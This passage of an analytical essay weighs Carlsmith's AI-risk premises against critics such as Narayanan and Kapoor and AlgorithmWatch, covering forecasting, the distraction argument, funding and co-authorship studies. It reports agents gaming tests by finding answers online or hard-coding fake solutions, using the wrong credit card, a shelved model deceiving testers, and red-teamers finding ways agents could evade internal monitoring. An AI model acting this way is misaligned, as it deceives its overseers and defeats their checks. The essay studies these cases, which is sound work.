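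That leaves subjective judgment, which varies widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with cash incentives for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

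A good track record can't show whom to believe either. The authors imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, with events of every probability equally common. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. She overstates that risk ten-thousandfold, but her forecasts differ from the first forecaster's on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Under a common scoring rule, an observer would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing the first forecaster score better.

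Some scoring rules encourage exaggeration. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero can never make up the lost score if it happens, so anyone who is unsure has a reason to estimate high. The authors also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it.

Carlsmith had to judge the probability of each premise himself, even though his calculation looks like deduction. The criticism therefore applies to his 5% estimate, but it does not make any of his premises less likely. It applies equally to the 1% estimate from the superforecasters who reviewed his report, and to any claim that the risk is negligible.

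Aryeh Englander pressed this point in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the authors' newsletter. He asked how they could say that restricting AI development was likely to increase existential risk if the forecasts were so unreliable. They had proposed policies that would do good on balance even if the risk was negligible, and he thought the policies should also do good if it was high. The essay has no good answer. Its authors say that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it concerns who has to justify a law, not how dangerous AI is. In safety engineering, Khlaaf's field, the developer bears the burden instead.

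Another reader argued that all such estimates lack a natural baseline. For an asteroid, the baseline is what will happen if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies work on making their products controllable as part of ordinary business, so a figure like 5% already assumes some amount of safety work. A government can't use it to work out how much difference more work would make.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities hold people to account by showing who predicts AI progress well. This is right about nearer events, such as when a model will pass a certain test, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favor forecasting those. It doesn't help with extinction, for the reason their two imaginary forecasters illustrate. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, reaches a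 similar conclusion. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low estimate of extinction risk, but that estimate would describe current AI rather than the systems people worry about.

### How normal is normal?

*AI as Normal Technology* states its most important limit near the beginning. It describes what it takes to be the median outcome and doesn't try to say what comes after that. Carlsmith's median outcome isn't a catastrophe either. Someone who puts the risk at 5% thinks that things will probably go fine, and could agree with nearly everything in the essay about how AI will probably develop. To answer Carlsmith, the essay would have to show that the bad outcomes are much less likely than 5%, and its doubts about probabilities make that awkward.

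*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the name. Its author took Narayanan to be predicting that AI would progress gradually over the next few decades to something very like AGI, able to replace people in much of what they do. If that is his forecast, "normal" is an odd word for it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) says that Narayanan's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. They may well want that, but it doesn't count against the essay's argument, just as the origins of transhumanism don't count against the argument for AI risk.

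The best-known rival forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in the same month as the essay. In it, AI systems take over AI research and escape human control within a few years. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write it, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He argued that diffusion was already faster than they thought, because doctors, lawyers and officials had begun using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. He also saw no reason to think that human ability was close to the limit of what is possible.

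In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and several AI 2027 authors later agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. This narrows the dispute a good deal, because much of the argument about control then depends on when strong AGI will arrive, which is a question about Carlsmith's first premise.

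### The evidence in 2026

The wider economy has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. When Thompson reviewed the evidence in spring 2026, growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate. These figures support slow diffusion but provide little evidence about control, because a country's unemployment rate would be the same whether or not its most advanced AI systems were trustworthy.

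Software has changed faster. In 2025, the authors thought that AI's effect on real software engineering was modest. By July 2026, Claude had rewritten all of Bun in another language in 11 days. In May 2026, the authors and their colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They found the announcement misleading in places, since the "single prompt" was thousands of lines long and Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. But they accepted that it added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

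They still think reliability is lagging. Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes their proposal that developers measure it separately from accuracy. An agent that books the right flight nine times out of ten is accurate by most standards, but few people would trust it to pay for flights. The release of a better or a disappointing model doesn't by itself settle whether the normal technology view is right. When interest in the essay surged after the release of GPT-5, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warned that people won over by their disappointment with the model might have misunderstood the thesis.

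AI research is a harder case for "AI as Normal Technology," which predicted that automation there would increase gradually, with no sudden moment at which AI begins to improve itself. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this prediction in *TasteVal*, which measures how well a model chooses experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. Efficiency on this measure had been doubling about every three months since December 2025, a pace that would multiply it by 16 in a year. Such growth would be gradual in that no single month would contain a jump, but it would leave institutions very little time to adapt.

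Narayanan and Kapoor answer that faster invention doesn't matter much, because the risks come from deployment. This overlooks the AI companies, which can use a new model in their own laboratories as soon as it exists, without any wider diffusion. If such a model were misaligned, only the company's own controls could stop it.

METR examined those controls at OpenAI in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. Outsiders found gaps and the company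 fixed at least one, as one would hope with an engineering problem. But a leading company had been training models without monitoring, one of the main methods on Narayanan and Kapoor's list.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own research contains milder examples of AI doing something other than what people asked. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, they and their colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 records of agents at work. In eight cases, an agent found the answers to a test online. Other agents wrote made-up solutions into their programs to get past automatic checks, and some used the wrong credit card to book a flight. These cases show that agents will take a route their developers didn't intend if it earns a good score, which is the mechanism behind Carlsmith's third premise, although none of the agents was trying to gain power.

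OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the most prominent recent case. The company planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) mentions more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, since the model misbehaved in testing and its developer held it back. It also supports Carlsmith's third premise, because one of the richest AI companies tried to build a well-behaved model and got one that deceived people more. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company was evidently satisfied with the new model's test results, but a model that had learned to hide its deception from the tests would also have produced good results.

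## The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The most common objection in AI ethics is that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming. This objection doesn't depend on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people could keep control of very capable AI. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", raised it against the 2023 pause letter, and *Nature* raised it in an editorial the same year.

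The complaint needs four premises:

1. Attention and money for dealing with AI's harms are limited.
2. Existential risk takes up a large share of them.
3. If people stopped talking about existential risk, much of that share would go to present harms.
4. Present harms deserve it more.

The first three premises are empirical. The fourth is a moral judgment, but it also depends on facts, such as how much a grant could achieve in either field. The third gets the least discussion, although the argument fails without it. If a donor to AI safety would otherwise have paid for malaria nets, persuading her to stop would not help someone wrongly accused of fraud because of a faulty algorithm.

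This is an objection to priorities, and none of its premises concerns what AI systems will be able to do. Someone could defend the fourth premise by arguing that the existential risk is close to zero, but that argument would require a technical objection.

### AlgorithmWatch and its funders

The fullest recent version of this claim comes from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that the organization takes long-term risks seriously, but that AGI and superintelligence get "outsized attention" while existing systems urgently need rules.

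AlgorithmWatch's *Transparency & Governance reporting* lists four funders that each provided more than 10% of its 2025 budget: the Alfred Landecker Foundation, Stiftung Mercator, the Schöpflin Stiftung and Germany's federal ministry for education and family affairs. Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar are not among them. Grants made up €1.93 million of AlgorithmWatch's €2.01 million income that year, according to its *Financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026).

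Ford, MacArthur and Luminate, a foundation that the Omidyars set up, do have an indirect link to AlgorithmWatch. They are partners in the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from many foundations. The fund's *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society* lists a grant of €165,607 to AlgorithmWatch, to last until December 2025. Even if AlgorithmWatch had spent it all in 2025, the grant would have been only about 8% of that year's income. It was mainly for work on enforcing European law, but also for journalism "to question the AI hype". The position paper appeared during the grant and loosely fits that purpose, but the grant description doesn't mention existential risk.

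### Three charges

In the paper, Loi and colleagues first accuse people who talk about AGI of technological determinism. These people, they argue, treat AGI's arrival as a fact that policy has to work around, when it should be a matter for policy to decide. As a result, they argue, people debate how to align superintelligence and stop asking which AI systems they want.

The charge of determinism fits some company leaders, such as Sam Altman, who wrote in early 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. It doesn't fit Carlsmith, who gave his first premise a probability of 65% and made the incentives to build dangerous systems a separate premise. It fits campaigners even less. Loi and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky as a pessimistic determinist, but in the article they cite he calls for shutting down AI development, which he would have no reason to do if he thought AGI was inevitable.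 They also call the assumption that AGI will exist "non-evidence-based", but they give no reason to think it is false, so this isn't a technical objection.

The second charge is false precision. Loi and colleagues write that expected utility theory, the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, ideally uses frequencies from repeated trials, such as coin flips, whereas probabilities of AGI are personal judgments. They cite Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue against such figures more fully. But the theory doesn't need frequencies, since the statistician Leonard Savage worked out a version for personal probabilities in 1954, because people often have to decide about things that have never happened before. The harder question is whether anyone should trust these particular judgments about AGI.

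They also suspect a bias toward dangers that are easy to model. In their example, violations of human rights erode democracy, a weakened democracy can't coordinate with others, and humanity then fails to deal with some existential threat. They call this "comparably plausible" to collapse through misaligned AI and say that longtermists give it much less attention. They admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research. It is also hard to call two disasters comparably plausible without comparing their probabilities, which they criticize others for doing.

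*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI could magnify other existential risks. If so, a grant to protect elections from AI might reduce both present harms and existential risk, and the two concerns would compete less than the distraction argument implies.

The last charge is that preventing extinction falsely appears to be a politically neutral goal, because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. Loi and colleagues argue that a calculation already favors one moral theory if it can count trillions of future lives but not dignity or justice. Many philosophers think of rights as limits on what anyone may do, whatever the benefits. On that view, a government can't excuse a discriminatory welfare system by pointing to the lives its AI safety program might save.

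This is a good objection to treating rights as one more quantity to add up, but it doesn't settle how to divide a budget. A foundation that funds AI safety isn't violating the rights of the people it could have helped instead, and a catastrophe that killed people would violate their rights too.

### Expected value and future generations

All three charges depend on a claim about expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability and adding the results. Loi and colleagues argue that if an outcome affects almost endless future generations, even a 1% chance of it will outweigh anything that affects only the present. They conclude that longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method, and that "one framework is designed to override the other".

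But a 1% chance of extinction is a strong reason to worry even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion living people, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million, about as many as died in the Second World War. The claim that such worry depends on counting future people is more accurate for very small risks. A one-in-a-million chance means 8,000 expected deaths among the living, and many other problems are worse than that. Someone who put it above those problems would probably be counting future people.

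These figures describe the whole risk, but a funder needs to know how much a grant would reduce it. The table below is for an imaginary $10 million program. The last column assumes that 10 quadrillion people could live in the future if humanity survives, a number Nick Bostrom has used as a low estimate.

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected deaths averted among people alive now | Cost per death averted | Expected future lives saved |
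|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $12,500 | 1 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | $1.25 million | 10 million |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | $125 million | 100,000 |

In the top row, the program is a good use of money even for someone who cares only about people alive now. In the bottom row, it is a terrible use of money for that person, but still looks better than almost anything else if future people count. AlgorithmWatch objects to letting future people override the result for present people in this way, and anyone who takes the last column at face value has to accept it. Nobody knows which row a real grant belongs in. A foundation has a reasonable case for helping the next 20,000 people whom a fraud detection system wrongly flags if it can see how to help them but can't see how its money would lower the risk of extinction.

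Counting future lives also works against present harms less consistently than Loi and colleagues think. If human rights violations can lead to the collapse of civilization, a longtermist would count the future lives at stake as a reason to prevent them, and so could rank some present harms very highly without changing method. Loi and colleagues could answer that the longtermist would then value rights only as a means to survival, but that is a different objection from the claim that longtermists must always rank present harms lower.

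### What headlines do to readers

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi, at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

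Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

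The table gives the estimated effect of the existential risk headlines on the average rating. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
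|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | +0.28* (1–5 scale) | – | +0.25* (1–5), +0.31 (1–10) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | +0.18* (1–5) | – | +0.12 (1–5), +0.14 (1–10) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | – | +0.36 (1–10) | +0.07 (1–10) |
| Impact of immediate harms | – | −0.42 (1–10) | +0.11 (1–10) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk and, in the first study, slightly more worried about immediate harms too. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms best fits the distraction argument, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051) and did not replicate in the larger third study. Hoes and Gilardi are more careful in their text than in their title, and say they found no consistent evidence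 of distraction.

The experiments have limits. Five headlines are very different from years of news coverage. More importantly, the measures that Hoes and Gilardi used to test the distraction hypothesis are all ratings, so a participant can give both extinction and biased algorithms ten out of ten. The first two studies also asked people to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi didn't use those rankings to test the hypothesis.

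*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against the simple claim that talk of extinction distracts individual readers from present harms, but notes that they leave open how it affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Legislative committees have limited time and foundations have limited money, so both have to choose between issues, and a survey of readers can't show what they choose.

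### Swoboda and colleagues on the argument's logic

Swoboda and colleagues examined the institutional side of this claim. They reconstructed it as an argument that talk of existential risk has four effects that distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

- **More hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply.
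- **Technology executives dominate policy debates.** Powerful industries have always done so, and tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down.
- **Companies steer discussion toward the future.** There is little evidence of this. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline.
- **Politicians write laws about future AI.** California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

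They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. They add that attention isn't always zero-sum, and that worry about a very large risk can lead people to look into smaller ones. They allow for some trade-offs, since removing prejudice from training data may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Their points about causes are convincing, especially the one about ChatGPT. Their argument about whether anything was lost is less convincing. They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics and funding for it had grown or held steady. But interest in AI as a whole grew enormously in that period, and AI ethics might have grown faster without a competitor. The vetoed California bill is a mixed example too, because the legislature had already spent time passing it.

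Swoboda and colleagues also consider the argument that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as recklessness or greed, so society can reduce those failings and needn't spend much on scenarios of machines taking over. They reply that someone would have to study those scenarios to find out which failings matter most. The argument also includes no reason why people can't work on both.

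### Budgets, staff and legislators' time

Politics offers plenty of evidence for the second premise. *Big bang, low bar* mentions discussions of existential risk at the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds the UK's 2023 summit and a donation of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute. Loi and colleagues point out that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that people worried about existential risk had access to a powerful politician, but it doesn't show what his office would have worked on without them.

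In English-language news, however, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found that existential risks came fifth of six categories in coverage, behind societal, legal, content safety and cognitive risks. Their paper, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to extract 47,731 negative impacts of AI from articles in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Environmental risks got the least coverage, which gives some support to AlgorithmWatch's complaint that people overlook the energy and water AI uses. In the United States, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that about 21% of articles from both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets covered misinformation, while the safety and failures of AI systems got little coverage.

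Legislators also talk a good deal about present harms. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analyzed what members of 33 parliaments said about AI and work. Lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what they said about threats, and control over workers another 19.5%. The study covers only work, so it can't show how much time existential risk took from other subjects. It does show that present harms compete with one another for attention. When members discussed regulation, they talked most about copyright and the creative industries, ahead of software that manages workers.

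In the United States, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. The committees consistently stressed benefits more than risks, and their discussions of risk were often cursory. In these states, enthusiasm for AI looks like a bigger rival to present harms than fear of extinction does. (Dhanaraj Thakur works at the Center for Democracy and Technology, which has a Humanity AI grant.)

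Some politicians have adopted the distraction argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

The evidence about staff is thin. Loi and colleagues looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025 and reported substantial resources going to speculative scenarios and fewer research openings on AI's effects on society, but they gave no counts. Still, the two kinds of work are likely to compete within a single company, because its managers divide one research budget between them.

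Funding for work on present harms appears to have grown. Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and their partners pledged more than $200 million in 2023 and, in 2025, another $500 million over five years, though both sums may include grants they would have made anyway. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that the fund raised the €10 million in 18 months. AlgorithmWatch's grant income rose by about 7% in 2025 and its average number of employees went from 21.5 to 27, though the unspent grants it carried forward fell by almost half.

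The first premise is clearly true for the groups that depend on this money. The European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* says that the fund renewed 14 grants and ended its support for ten other groups. AlgorithmWatch is not on the list of renewals. The announcement doesn't blame AI safety for the cuts. The fund's earlier review, *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), found that its grantees relied heavily on the Open Society Foundations, the Bosch foundation and Luminate, and that several worried some of these funders were rethinking their strategies.

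The third premise therefore has little support. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety, but a donor who came to AI through effective altruism might otherwise have funded work on malaria or pandemics. The premise is more plausible for public money. When a government gives an AI institute a fixed budget, researchers assigned to loss of control are unavailable to test welfare software. A much better test of the distraction argument than readers' opinions would be records of how such an institute's projects and staff changed as ministers grew more worried about extinction.

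## The cases compared, premise by premise

The table below compares ten of the critics' texts using Carlsmith's six premises. It marks whether each text argues against a premise, only asserts that it is false, or does neither (a dash). It treats the objections about priorities, politics and origins in the same way. Passages that support a premise don't count as replies to it. For example, Gebru and Torres's point that nobody can properly test a general system gets no mark, because it suggests that safe systems are harder to build.

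The ten texts are not a representative sample. They were chosen because they are well known and discuss existential risk or how capable AI is. Much of the work the foundations fund discusses neither topic, so the table makes engagement with the subject look more common than it is. Another reader might grade a few cells differently. *The AI Con* has no row because it repeats the account of language models that Bender and her co-authors had already given.

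| Text | 1. Can be built | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to make safe | 4. Great damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Priorities | Political | Origins | Link to the foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stochastic Parrots" (2021) | argued | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | None: older than DAIR |
| Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) | argued | – | – | – | – | – | argued | – | – | Slight: Mozilla Foundation money |
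| Statement on the pause letter (2023) | asserted | – | – | – | – | – | argued | argued | asserted | Partial: DAIR published it and employed Gebru |
| Gebru and Torres (2024) | – | – | – | – | – | – | argued | argued | argued | Close: Gebru founded DAIR |
| Ahmed and colleagues (2024) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | argued | argued | Slight: an editor worked at Data & Society |
| Khlaaf and colleagues on military AI (2024–2025) | – | – | – | – | – | – | argued | argued | – | Close: AI Now staff |
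| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) | – | – | – | – | – | – | argued | argued | – | Slight: one of 16 authors at Data & Society |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | argued | argued | argued | argued | argued | – | asserted | argued | – | Slight: general grants to the publisher |
| AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* (2025) | argued | – | – | – | – | – | argued | argued | argued | Close: foundation-funded institute |
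| Loi and colleagues (2025) | asserted | – | – | – | – | – | argued | argued | argued | Slight: about 8% of a year's income |

### Which premises drew an argument

The first premise, that people will be able to build very capable planning systems, is the only one that several critics argue against. Four texts give reasons to doubt it, and two more reject it without giving any. Only Narayanan and Kapoor argue against the second, third, fourth and fifth. Nobody argues against the sixth, that permanently losing power to such systems would be an existential catastrophe. Criticism of longtermism comes closest, but a permanent loss of control would affect everyone alive at the time as well as future generations.

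Most of the critics therefore put their technical effort into the first premise, where it was least likely to succeed. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report disagreed with him mainly about the last three premises, whose probabilities multiply to about 25% on his figures and 0.5% on theirs. AI's results in 2026 have also supported the first premise more than any other.

The other columns have more entries. Eight texts make a political objection, seven object to priorities and four argue from origins. AI Now Institute, for example, says that companies such as OpenAI revived the idea of AGI in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. Loi and colleagues argue that worry about superintelligence costs AI companies nothing in the near term, because either AI stays controllable and the profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. This argument overlooks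 that governments might respond to the worry with a licensing system or a ban on superintelligence, either of which would cost those companies a great deal.

A text's closeness to the foundations predicts very little about whether it argues against a technical premise. One of the three texts with a close link does so, as do three of the other seven, and changing one grade in the table could reverse that comparison. The text with by far the most technical argument was written by two researchers with a grant from Open Philanthropy, the main funder on the other side. The timing also counts against a simple explanation based on funding, since the two AI Now grants described earlier date from 2026, later than all of these texts.

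### What the money explains

Funders might shape what their grantees write, by asking for certain conclusions or making them afraid to reach different ones. Or they might select people whose views already suit them, and give those people salaries and an audience.

There is little sign that funders shaped the researchers' answers. Gebru and Bender published their view of language models before DAIR existed, and none of the published grant purposes includes replying to the AI risk argument. Mike Kubzansky, as head of Omidyar Network, wrote that people shouldn't reject the possibility of long-term risk. Grantees who call the danger imaginary go further than he did, and they would probably have used milder language if they were trying to please him.

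Selection is much harder to rule out. Ford and MacArthur had some idea of what Gebru thought about superhuman machines when they helped her start DAIR. But a foundation can end up with skeptics without looking for them. Suppose 80% of the researchers who study AI and discrimination think existential risk is overblown. A foundation that picked ten of them purely for their work on discrimination would get about eight skeptics. The grant descriptions fit this explanation, since they suggest the grants were for purposes other than promoting skepticism.

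Academic discipline explains the rows of the table better than money does. A linguist argued that language models don't understand language. A safety engineer compared AI with nuclear plants, researchers doing ethnography described a community, and two computer scientists who test AI agents argued about reliability and control. Most of these people answered with the tools they already had. (Gebru is an exception, a computer scientist who co-wrote a paper largely about the history of ideas.)

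Some critics may not know the argument well. In Field's survey, 63% of the AI experts, and 70% of the academics among them, had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for nearly any goal. The least worried respondents knew the least about such concepts. Most respondents were machine learning academics, so the figures may not hold for AI ethics researchers. But a researcher who has never come across the idea can't rebut the third premise. Unfamiliarity can't explain Torres's silence on it, though, because Torres spent ten years in the movement.

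### Critics outside the foundations' circle

If foundation money led critics to focus on politics instead of the premises, critics without it should write more about the premises. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) is a useful comparison because El Louadi, who works at the University of Tunis, has no evident tie to the three foundations. His paper contains more technical argument than most of the ten texts.

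He mainly argues that nobody has observed an AI system improving itself in a sustained way, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good predicted it. In experiments, the gains leveled off after a cycle or two, and human researchers devised every major advance in design between 2023 and 2025. Annual spending on research grew from $52 billion in 2021 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. He also argues that chatbots' flattery of their users looks like excessive deference rather than a drive for power.

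These technical objections are real but have weaknesses. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* relies less on AI rapidly improving itself than other versions of the argument do, as Carlsmith says at the start. Flattery could even be an example of his third premise, since the developers wanted honest answers and got a system that seeks approval. El Louadi was writing in November 2025, and within a year Claude Opus 5.5 was choosing AI experiments more efficiently than human experts.

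After the technical part, El Louadi follows Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, in arguing that talk of extinction draws attention away from the companies that control most of the world's computing power. He apparently has no foundation money, yet he makes the same political objection as the funded critics. He isn't a fully independent case, however, because Whittaker co-founded AI Now, has written with Khlaaf, and is listed in the institute's report *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). Foundation money may therefore have helped spread the objection to him even if he never received any.

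Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy, disputes more of the premises. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024), he finds three fallacies in stories of AI doom: believing that machines can have general intelligence, giving them humanlike goals such as self-preservation, and misjudging the power that superior calculation brings. The second bears on Carlsmith's third premise and the last on his fifth. Carlsmith can answer the second objection, because the systems he describes would avoid being switched off in order to finish a task, without any humanlike wish to live. The subtitle of the journal version, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), adds an objection about priorities, calling AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance".

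Blake Richards and his co-authors also disputed the later premises. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a rogue AI would run into physical limits and that people would have many natural checkpoints at which to reduce the danger. The AI would need people until the whole economy was automated, and they could change course long before then.

These outsiders argue against the later premises more often than the ten texts do. Patronage could explain the difference, but so could their different aims. El Louadi, Mueller and Richards set out to refute a thesis about superintelligence, while AI Now and AlgorithmWatch took up the subject during other work because they thought it was hindering that work.

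Company employees also make the political objection. Some of the authors who wanted researchers to stop treating AGI as their main goal worked at Google, which has no obvious reason to pay for that argument. One of the group, in Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, said its members came from industry, policy and academia.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

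The most useful evidence would be what researchers wrote before and after their first grant. If foundations shape arguments, researchers should become more dismissive of existential risk after the grant. Their views should stay the same if foundations only select, and a disproportionate number of rejected applicants should be equally qualified people who take the risk seriously. Renewal decisions could also help, since a grantee who lost her funding after publicly changing her mind about extinction would be stronger evidence than mission statements.

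To test the effect of discipline, someone could compare funded critics with people in the same departments who never had a foundation grant. If neither group addresses the later premises, funding is probably not the reason the critics skip them.

Part of the data for such a test already exists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classified 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers by how they engage with the other field, and published the annotations. They leave open whether particular funders encourage confrontation, but anyone could investigate this by adding the papers' funding acknowledgments to the data. The samples would be small, because only 26 of the AI ethics papers confront AI safety outright and 21 try to build a bridge to it. If 8 of the 26 confrontational papers had foundation money and 3 of the 21 bridging papers did, the difference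 could easily be due to chance. The acknowledgments may also omit general operating support, the kind of grant Ford favors most.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the gap between the fields by looking at co-authorship. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two people from the same field. The figure would have been about half if authors had chosen collaborators without regard to field.

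The separation is real, but 83.1% probably overstates it. The study sorted papers by keyword, and 51% of the authors in the network had work matching both the safety and ethics lists. The separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) fit the total exactly if the study either dropped these mixed authors or assigned each to one side, and either choice removes much of the mixing from the result.

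In the abstract, Roytburg and Miller also say that 5% of papers are responsible for over 85% of the connections between the fields, but the results in the body of the study are about authors. The best-connected 5% of people are on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors from one community to the other. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of the concentration arises simply because a few people write many papers with many colleagues.

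Co-authorship is a poor measure of whether people have answered each other's arguments. Ozy Brennan replied to Torres at length without the two writing anything together, and a safety researcher and an ethics researcher can build a dataset together without mentioning extinction. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their method measures social and institutional separation and can miss an exchange of ideas. They also used only conference papers, which left out Carlsmith's report and most of the texts in the table above.

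### Did AI safety writers answer AI ethics any better?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried to measure how much AI ethics and AI safety researchers engage with each other's work. Their AI ethics sample is every paper published since 2018 at the field's two main conferences, and their AI safety sample combines an existing collection with the work of 35 laboratories and researchers. They used a language model to score how far each paper addressed the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns.

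It found that 95.4% of the papers did not engage. Among AI ethics papers, 75% never refer to AI safety, and 60% of AI safety papers never refer to AI ethics. Confrontation is more common in AI ethics (1.48% of papers against 0.34%), and attempts at bridging are more common in AI safety (2.14% against 1.19%). Together, these two kinds of serious engagement make up about 2.7% of AI ethics papers and 2.5% of AI safety papers. By this measure, AI safety researchers have responded to the other field about as rarely as AI ethics researchers have, though more politely.

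These figures are rough. The two authors checked the model's scores for every paper it first put in a rare category, but for only 100 of those it scored as disengaged. Even if all 100 of those scores were correct, the model could have missed engagement in up to 3% of the rest, or about 100 papers. The authors also changed some of their own scores after reading the model's reasons, which would have raised the rate of agreement.

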